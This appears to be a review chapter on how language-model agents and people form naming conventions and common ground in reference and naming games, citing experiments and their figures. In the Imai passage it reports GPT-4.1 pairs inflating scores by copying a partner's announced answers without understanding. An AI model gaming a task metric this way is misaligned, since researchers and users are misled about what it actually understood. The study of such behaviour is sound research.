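Wang and colleagues constructed artificial pairs to estimate how much partners' words would have matched anyway, as Healey and colleagues did in their study of everyday speech. They matched each round from one pair with a round from another pair that had the same target and came at about the same stage of the game. Where possible, the two rounds also had the same outcome and a similar number of turns. Both members of an artificial pair had experience with the piece, but not with each other.

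The researchers then counted the turns that contained at least one expression used by both partners, treating variants such as "angular piece" and "angular shape" as the same. Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared expression in the real pairs, but very few did in the artificial pairs. Among agents, 97.9 per cent of turns contained one in the real pairs and 98.2 per cent in the artificial pairs.

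Matching words are therefore poor evidence that two agents have built common ground. But the result doesn't show that shared history had no effect, because the agents' score was already close to the maximum. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with seven for people. If each token had a 5 per cent chance of belonging to a shared expression, a seven-token turn would contain at least one such token 30 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁷), and a 59-token turn 95 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues measured how much shared material each round contained, real agent pairs reused slightly more than artificial pairs in the middle of the game. The agents also didn't shorten their descriptions, which is better evidence that they had not formed pacts.

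The study has other limits. It tested only GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, because Llama 3.2 Vision could not read the labels reliably and GPT-4o kept revealing them. Agent sessions averaged 20 rounds and human sessions 78, so agent pairs averaged only 1.7 descriptions of each piece that came up, compared with 3.9 for human pairs. Wang and colleagues reply that people had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention. All the agents saw boards from a single human session.

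The game didn't reward either people or agents for short messages, but talking takes people time and effort. Clark's principle of least collaborative effort implies that an agent has no reason to shorten its descriptions if it doesn't treat producing words as effort.

### Earlier models

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) found much the same with older models. Each model described four similar pictures to a GPT-4 listener, six times each. When given only the rules, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 mostly repeated themselves.

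Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit. When they asked for shorter and shorter messages, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude complied but kept changing the words, so the listener had to interpret a new name each time. The three models shortened their descriptions and kept to the same words only after they were also told to reuse words from their earlier messages, which in effect told them how to form a pact.

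GPT-4 did better as a listener than as a speaker. When it followed transcripts of human speakers whose descriptions were getting shorter, its accuracy rose over the game, much as people's does. Pickering and Garrod hold that people use the same representations for speaking and listening, so a person who learns to follow short names should also tend to produce them. GPT-4 learned to follow short names without starting to produce them.

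Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, used a game in which each player has three photographs and must work out which ones their partner also has. Over three rounds, people scored 16.6 out of 18, using 338 words and 74 turns. Pairs of GPT-4.1 agents scored 15.0, using 800 words but only 15 turns. GPT-4o-mini pairs scored 13.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku pairs scored 12.6. All three models used fewer words in the third round than in the first, but their word counts fell less steadily than people's. The models had been instructed to finish as quickly as possible.

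Some of GPT-4.1's points came from copying. Suppose A should mark its photographs common, different, common, and B should mark its own different, common, common. If A announces its answers and B copies them, B will get only one right. But if the correct answers are the same for both players, B will get full marks without understanding anything about A's photographs. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more per round, out of six, when the correct answers coincided. For people, the difference was less than 0.1. Imai and colleagues reduced GPT-4.1's difference to 0.26 with a new prompt, in which they told the agents not to reveal their guesses and that shorter dialogues would score higher. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 also shortened its messages more steadily, though still less than people did.

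### Training that rewards success and brevity

If agents write long descriptions because nothing penalises length, penalising it should change their behaviour. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested this by training Gemma-3-12B as a speaker in simulated games with a listener model. At each point in a game, the speaker produced four descriptions of the same picture, and the listener guessed the picture from each one. The researchers trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked to any that were longer or had failed.

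They never compared a description with earlier ones from the same game, so they didn't directly reward the speaker for shortening its messages over time. But a brief description that confuses the listener at first may work later, when the listener can look back at the speaker's earlier descriptions of the picture. Training therefore favours longer descriptions early in a game and shorter ones later.

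Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners with the trained speaker. Over a game with photographs, the speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter and listeners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. By the end of the game, people also responded faster to this speaker than to models that had not learned to shorten their messages.

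The researchers also trained speakers on success or brevity alone. Speakers rewarded only for success gave accurate descriptions, but these became 7 per cent longer over the game. Speakers rewarded only for brevity sent messages so uninformative that a GPT-5-mini listener did little better than chance. When trained with both rewards, Pixtral-12B also learned to shorten its messages to GPT-5-mini, from about nine words to just under eight.

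This supports Clark's view that names get shorter because partners save effort while making sure they are understood. It also suggests that the agents in the earlier studies lacked the incentive to shorten names more than the ability. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) took another approach with Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8b. According to Vaduguru and colleagues, it used examples from television scripts in which characters refer to the same thing repeatedly.

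Vaduguru and colleagues didn't test whether the short names were specific to each pair. Someone who had not seen the earlier rounds might have understood them just as well, in which case the speaker had learned to be concise without forming pacts. The shared-history control could help settle this. Some of the human speakers in their study also kept giving long, changing descriptions, so people differed from untrained models only on average.

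### Conventions in populations of agents

Agents can agree on a name with little communication. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each game, two agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but the prompt described only two players and didn't mention a population.

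The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. With each model, the population settled on a single letter, and so did populations of up to 200 agents. When the researchers later asked models given this prompt whether they were playing one opponent or a population, the models always answered one opponent. This fits Skyrms's account of convention better than Lewis's, because the agents reached a population-wide convention without expecting anything of the population.

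When only the letters Q and M were available, the population of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M more often than on Q. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this bias, because agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, a rate consistent with chance. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

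*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether agreement in populations of GPT-4o agents reflects reasoning, bias or chance. The answer there depends partly on population size and how strongly agents adapt to what they hear.

### Did the training data supply the convention?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models' training data probably included text about such games. They gave the instructions to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most of the models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had worked. Many also predicted that everyone would converge. The agents could therefore be reproducing what their training data said about conventions. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code discards an agent's other options after a match, which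 makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice whatever its training data contained.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that keeping the successful name is a standard part of the naming game. They also point out that if pairs stuck to their first success, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would not agree.

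Suppose agents always repeat a letter after a match and switch to their partner's letter after a mismatch. An agent playing M and an agent playing Q will swap letters, leaving the number of Ms and Qs unchanged. If half the population starts with each letter, it will stay evenly divided. Llama 3.1 agents nearly followed this rule after their first game, repeating 99.4 per cent of successful letters and switching after 97.3 per cent of failures. Agreement must therefore come from exceptions to the rule and from what agents do with longer histories.

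So knowing the textbook strategy doesn't explain the result. Barrie and Törnberg are still right that the experiment can't separate learning within the game from habits picked up in training, and the preference for M must come from training somehow. They concede that experiments on people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

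Flint Ashery and colleagues' other evidence is that a few stubborn agents could overturn a settled convention. Models that were just following a script in which everyone converges should have kept to the convention. But the number of agents needed varied widely. In Llama 3 populations, 2 per cent were enough to replace the weaker of two letters, while in Llama 2 populations it could take 67 per cent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 12 models, including Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers could estimate a tipping point for seven of them. Two tipped at 20 per cent, just below the human range of 21 to 25 per cent, and five needed at least 30 per cent. Agents therefore form conventions somewhat as people do, but a designer can't assume that these will be as stable as human ones.

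### Whose name wins in a mixed group?

Real systems often combine a strong model with cheaper ones. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models in each population, for example eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled this memory with a meaningless label assigned to the agent's model, such as "fmhja". The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

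The tests covered seven model families, including GPT-5 and a set of Gemini Flash models up to 3.8. In every family, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. Populations of two models adopted the stronger model's label 67 per cent of the time for GPT-5 and 81 per cent for Claude. When the researchers mixed similar-sized models from different families (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B), none clearly dominated.

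Minegishi and colleagues explain this with the replicator dynamics that Skyrms used. Write xₖ for label k's share of what agents say and wₖ for the strength of the model that started with it. Then

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ (wₖxₖ − Σ wₗxₗ²),

where the sum is over all the labels and a unit of time is roughly how long it takes an agent to replace its whole memory. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label starts with a third of the total, the sum is (3.44 + 3.19 + 2.52)/9, or about 1.02. The largest model's label then grows at a rate of (1/3)(3.44/3 − 1.02), or about 4 percentage points per unit of time. The second label grows by between 1 and 2 points, and the smallest model's label shrinks by about 6. The dynamics are noisy, but the largest Gemma model's label won 78 per cent of the time.

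A model with a high strength produces the most common label in its memory more often than the label's share of that memory would predict. It is therefore slower to switch from a label it has often received, and it repeatedly sends that label to the other agents. The researchers estimated the strengths from the same runs, so predicting the outcome in new populations would be a better test.

This mechanism resembles priming and doesn't depend on accuracy, because there was no correct label. These results suggest that a stronger model would have more influence even when it had no extra information, although greater influence may often be justified on factual questions.

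### Codes that fail with strangers

Agents that learn to communicate only with each other can develop a code that nobody else understands. Suppose several pairs separately learn Lewis's lantern game, and each settles on one of the two perfect codes at random. Each pair is always right when its members work together, but a sexton from one pair and a Revere from another will have the same code only half the time. When their codes differ, they will always give the wrong warning. With ten signals for ten equally likely states, agents from different pairs would be right only 10 per cent of the time on average.

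AI researchers encountered this problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints about colour or number. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves can learn that a hint about a red card means "play your newest card". This works with the partners they trained with, but an agent from another training run may take the same hint to mean something else.

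Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play in 2020. During training, they randomly relabel the parts of the game that are interchangeable, such as the colours in Hanabi, so the partners can't rely on an arbitrary association with red. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Players who train together will settle on one of the nine, but players who trained separately will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If the labels change at random, players can't single out one of those nine, so the best choice is the tenth lever, which gives 0.9 every time. Like Schelling's travellers at Grand Central Station, they choose the option that stands out.

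Other-play prevents agents from relying on arbitrary codes, but it doesn't give them a shared code. If nothing distinguishes the two lantern codes, strangers still have to settle on one as they play. The designer also has to know in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, and that is much harder for open-ended conversation than for cards.

Language models already share much of their language because they all learned from human writing. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker models could therefore work with people and with GPT-5-mini, even though they hadn't trained with either. The training method probably helped too. The listener model had learned from ordinary human captions, and the researchers trained only the speaker, so the two could not develop a private language together. If developers trained both at once and rewarded brevity, they would lose that safeguard.

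Researchers could test for this by adapting Mills's experiment with new partners. They could train several pairs separately, swap the partners, and compare their success with that of the original pairs. They should do this at the start of a game and again halfway through. A drop in success at the start would show that the pairs had learned a code in training, and a larger drop halfway through would show that they had also formed names during play.

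## Common ground between people and AI systems

People and language models share most of a language, but they still have to agree on what to call new things and check that they have understood each other. Researchers have studied both how people adapt to machines and how machines adapt to people.

### Why people copied a computer's words

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) describes five experiments in which people took turns with a partner, naming pictures and picking out the ones the partner named. The researchers told participants that the partner was either a person or a computer, but all the partner's responses came from a script. Participants tended to reuse the partner's names for things. Wu and Cai report that participants did so more when they believed the partner was a computer, in both typed and spoken dialogue. Participants also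 copied a computer more when the researchers introduced it as a basic system than as an advanced one, although the two behaved identically.

A belief that computers are bad at language can explain these differences. Priming can't, because people saw or heard the same words in each case. Suppose a woman would normally say "bus", but her computer partner has just used the word "coach", which it evidently recognises. If she thinks a basic computer recognises only 70 per cent of everyday words, saying "bus" carries a 30 per cent risk of failure, so she has a good reason to copy. If she thinks it recognises 99 per cent of them, copying gains her almost nothing. Wu and Cai cite a 2021 study in which Mandarin speakers also copied more names from a partner introduced as a child or a non-native adult than from a native adult. So copying may depend on how competent the partner seems rather than on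 whether it is a machine.

Beliefs about the partner seem to matter less for grammar. In *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices* (Cowan, Branigan and colleagues, 2015), people played a spoken picture game with a person, a computer with a humanlike voice or a computer with a robotic one. They rated the humanlike computer as more advanced, flexible and competent, but reused their partner's sentence structures to much the same extent with all three. They even used "a circle that is purple" after hearing that structure, although people normally say "a purple circle" about 95 per cent of the time.

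This fits Pickering and Garrod's view that priming is automatic, at least for sentence structure. It also makes sense if speakers think about what a partner will understand, because even a limited computer that produces "a circle that is purple" can probably process "a purple circle", but it might not recognize both "bus" and "coach".

### Do people treat language models as computers or as people?

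Wu and Cai expect the extra copying to weaken because people don't generally think of current language models as poor language users. They cite a 2025 experiment by Li, in which people talked to the same human partner but reused fewer of the partner's sentence structures when they believed it was an AI. Branigan and colleagues found the opposite, but they studied names rather than grammar. A better test of the prediction would repeat the experiments by Branigan and colleagues with a partner introduced as a current language model.

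Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real conversations between ChatGPT and its users, who had agreed to share them. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For any word or type of word, she measured how far speaker B converged on speaker A by

P(B uses it | A has just used it) − P(B uses it).

If a user writes "code" in 10 per cent of her messages, but in 25 per cent of those that follow a message containing "code", her score is 0.15. Blevins calculated average scores for function words, such as articles and prepositions, and for common nouns. For comparison, she used two collections of English conversations between people.

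| Who is converging | Function words | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users, on ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

Blevins concludes that people adapt to a language model about as much as they adapt to each other, while the model adapts far more than a person would. ChatGPT also scored higher on adaptation than its users in the other seven languages she studied.

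The comparison is less secure than it looks, because the scores depend on how often each speaker uses a word in the first place. We can rewrite the measure as

(1 − P(A uses it)) × (P(B uses it | A did) − P(B uses it | A didn't)).

Suppose each partner is 20 percentage points more likely to use an article if the other has just used one, and that articles appear in 90 per cent of the model's messages and 30 per cent of the user's. The user's adaptation score is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the model's is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The model appears to adapt seven times as much as the user, although they influence each other equally.

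A long message is likely to contain most types of function word. The English ChatGPT conversations averaged about 430 tokens per exchange, compared with about 40 in the technical-support chats, presumably because ChatGPT writes long replies. Its users may therefore adapt more than their scores suggest. The noun scores can also mislead, because two partners discussing a program will both say "code" whether or not either influences the other.

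*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2026) gives further evidence that models match too closely. The models it tested wrote replies within existing human conversations and often matched the style of the conversation more than people do. Larger models did this less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions did it less than those without that training.

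### Learning German from a voice AI

Li's experiment varied only the participants' beliefs about their partner, but a real AI partner also changes the language they hear. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues (2026), in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?*, asked 78 university students of German to find the differences between two versions of a haunted house. Each student did this once with a classmate and once with a voice AI, using different rooms.

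The researchers counted how often a student first used a grammatical pattern soon after their partner had used it. One such pattern was "mit dem Hund" ("with the dog"), where "mit" requires the dative case. When the researchers counted only the partner's last 15 patterns, students picked up an average of 5.2 from the AI and 3.2 from their classmates. The AI also introduced more than twice as many new words as the classmates did. Students adopted 9 per cent of the AI's new words and 16 per cent of their classmates', but this difference was not reliable once the researchers accounted for how much each partner said.

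Li's participants copied less grammar from a supposed AI, while these students copied more from a real AI than from their classmates. The results are compatible because the AI spoke in complete, regular sentences, while the classmates were learners who hesitated and restarted. A fluent German speaker might have had the same effect as the AI.

### Models that don't check

A person can copy a model's words without knowing whether it has understood her. To find out, she needs the model to show how it has interpreted her, or to ask when it isn't sure. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, summarise a 2025 study by Shaikh and others, who looked for grounding acts, such as requests for clarification, in logs of conversations with language models. The models initiated grounding far less often than people did, so they responded as if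 they had already established common ground. Early failures to ground also predicted poor performance later. This may be because misunderstandings build up, or because some requests are harder throughout.

Models also have trouble repairing a misunderstanding after the user points it out. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Poelitz and others in which people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. The model sometimes failed to clarify when asked, or kept an assumption after the user corrected it. People adopted the model's names for things more often than it adopted theirs.

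This last result is compatible with the finding that models match their users too closely, because a model can repeat many of a user's nouns and still keep using its own name for the one piece the partners need to identify. Blevins's scores average over all the common nouns in a conversation, most of which the partners never had to agree on.

### People and models in the same reference game

Zeng, Li and colleagues tested every combination of human and AI partners on one task. A director described 12 baskets in order, and a matcher picked them out of a set that included four extras. Individual baskets, like tangrams, have no obvious names. The partners typed freely to each other and played four rounds with the same baskets. The AI was GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning turned off. People were not told in advance whether their partner was a human or an AI.

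The table gives the average change from one round to the next. The last column counts the content words in the basket descriptions.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy, in percentage points | Words describing baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 | −36.6 |
| Person | AI | 22 | no reliable change | −32.0 |
| AI | Person | 17 | −15.3 | −37.3 |
| AI | AI | 18 | −5.3 | no reliable change |

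Human pairs became more accurate while saying less, as Clark's account predicts. People who directed an AI shortened their descriptions almost as much, but without any gain in accuracy. When the AI directed a person, its descriptions also became shorter, but accuracy fell steeply. The words in those descriptions overlapped less and less from one round to the next, so the person had less information and couldn't rely on the earlier names.

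However, the AI couldn't see the pictures from previous rounds, whereas people could remember them. Zeng, Paige and colleagues explain that the earlier study gave the AI only the transcripts of those rounds, on the grounds that people could no longer see the pictures either. The AI could reread an old description without seeing which basket it had referred to, much like Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's students who listened to a tangram game without seeing the figures. When Zeng, Paige and colleagues restored the pictures and made some other changes, pairs of AI agents were highly accurate. They didn't test mixed pairs, so we don't know how much of the decline with human matchers came from the missing pictures.

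Mixed pairs also did badly in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones and colleagues, 2026), which used tangrams and had partners swap roles between rounds. The director wrote one description, the matcher chose a figure without being able to ask questions, and the program told both whether the choice was right. Human pairs and AI pairs became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, but mixed pairs did not develop conventions in this way. After Jones and colleagues instructed the model to write more like a person, its messages became as short as people's, but mixed pairs were still less accurate and reused fewer words than the other pairs.

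Message length therefore can't be the whole problem. People and models may also interpret the figures differently. Two copies of a model are likely to associate a tangram with the same object, just as Friston and Frith's songbirds could follow each other because they had the same generative model. A short name based on that resemblance will probably work between the copies, but a person may see something else. Pairing models from different developers would help test this. If those pairs fail as human-AI pairs do, the advantage of AI pairs comes from having identical partners.

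GPT-5.5 is the only model released in 2026 with results from these games, and it played the basket game with copies of itself. When Zeng, Paige and colleagues told it to be informative but concise, it used an average of 710 words per round. When they told it to keep shortening its descriptions, it used 76 per cent fewer words and still got 97.5 per cent right in the last round. It evidently can use short names, but it didn't infer from the general instruction that it should. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the instruction to shorten may not account for the whole effect. It is still unknown how GPT-5.5 would do with a person who sees the baskets differently.

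### Chatbots designed to match their users

Developers can also design a chatbot to match its user. In a 2026 experiment, people exchanged information about the positions of landmarks on a map with a partner that was really a bot, while an eye tracker recorded signs of mental effort. When the bot reused people's sentence structures, they completed the task more easily and with less effort, but only to a certain degree. This supports Pickering and Garrod's claim that alignment makes conversation easier. The limited benefit is also consistent with the evidence from human pairs, where matching helped less than making contributions that fit together.

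Matching a user's vocabulary is technically easy for a language model. *Towards Stable and Personalised Profiles for Lexical Alignment in Spoken Human-Agent Dialogue* (Schaaij, Boumans and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel-planning study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo either to use words like the user's or to avoid them. The model's replies differed in alignment as intended, although a person had first corrected their content.

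Schaaij and colleagues want to build a voice assistant for older Dutch people with dementia, who may have trouble finding words. An assistant that copied what such a person had just said could repeat a mistake, so the researchers propose using a profile of the words the person normally favours. They tested the idea on interviews with Dutch veterans, most of them in their eighties, because they had no recordings of Dutch speakers with dementia. A profile made from ten minutes of speech still represented a veteran's vocabulary well later in the interview. They have not yet tested whether using such a profile makes conversation easier.

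A profile like this could help a chatbot choose familiar words, but the chatbot can't use it to work out which of two photographs a woman means by "the one at the beach", because that depends on what she and the chatbot have already discussed.

### What a chat window makes cheap and costly

Clark and Brennan's account of how media constrain conversation helps to explain why models and their users may leave misunderstandings uncorrected. In a chat window, both partners can reread earlier messages, so they should need to agree on a name for something only once. But the user can't nod, frown or say "uh huh" while a reply is appearing, and the model can't see the user hesitate, so evidence of understanding usually has to wait for the next message.

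The window also divides the work unevenly, because a reply that takes the model little effort to write can take the user a long time to read. In the basket game with the general instruction, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents exchanged about 1,250 words per round, which would take a person more than five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Under Clark's principle of least collaborative effort, which counts both partners' effort, a long reply can be inefficient even if it was easy to write.

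It can therefore be worth asking a question before answering. Suppose the user needs 10 seconds to read and answer a clarifying question, but 60 seconds to read and correct a reply to the wrong question. If asking would prevent the mistake, it saves time on average whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above one in six. When the chance is lower, the model could instead begin its reply by stating how it has interpreted the request. The user can read this in a moment, and it gives her specific evidence of whether the model understood her, which a reply of "understood" doesn't.

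Speaking brings back some cues that typing removes, but not necessarily the timing of human conversation. Scheinberg and colleagues' students took about 67 turns with a classmate and 22 with the AI, and spoke for 48 per cent of the session with the classmate and 37 per cent with the AI. The researchers had told the AI to keep its turns to one or two sentences, yet it still took up more of the time. It also treated 0.2 seconds of silence as the end of a turn. Many learners pause for longer than that, so it may sometimes have interrupted them. Classmates could also see each other, in person or on Zoom, so the AI's behaviour doesn't account for the whole difference.

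### Does matching make people think they have been understood?

A chatbot that uses the same words as its user may seem to have understood her when it hasn't. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence is Ren and colleagues' work on similar languages and Savitsky and colleagues' work on friends and spouses, in which feeling similar raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. A chatbot's matching style might have the same effect, but a user could also discount the similarity because she knows chatbots copy people.

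Repeating a user's words is good evidence of understanding only if the partner would repeat them much less often without understanding them. Suppose a person repeats an unusual name 80 per cent of the time when he has understood it and 40 per cent when he hasn't. If the user thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he had understood, hearing him repeat the name should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. Now suppose a chatbot repeats the name 95 per cent of the time when it has understood and 90 per cent when it hasn't. Its repetition should raise her estimate from 50 per cent to only 51. A user who interprets the chatbot's repetition as she would a person's will therefore overestimate the chance that it has understood by about 15 percentage points.

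To test this, researchers could give a chatbot requests that have two plausible meanings. They would vary how closely it matched the user's wording and, separately, how often it chose the intended meaning. Before seeing the result, users would estimate the chance that the chatbot had chosen correctly. If matching misleads people, closer matching should raise their estimates even when accuracy stays the same. In another version, the chatbot would also say which meaning it had chosen. Users could then check its interpretation, so matching should affect their estimates much less.
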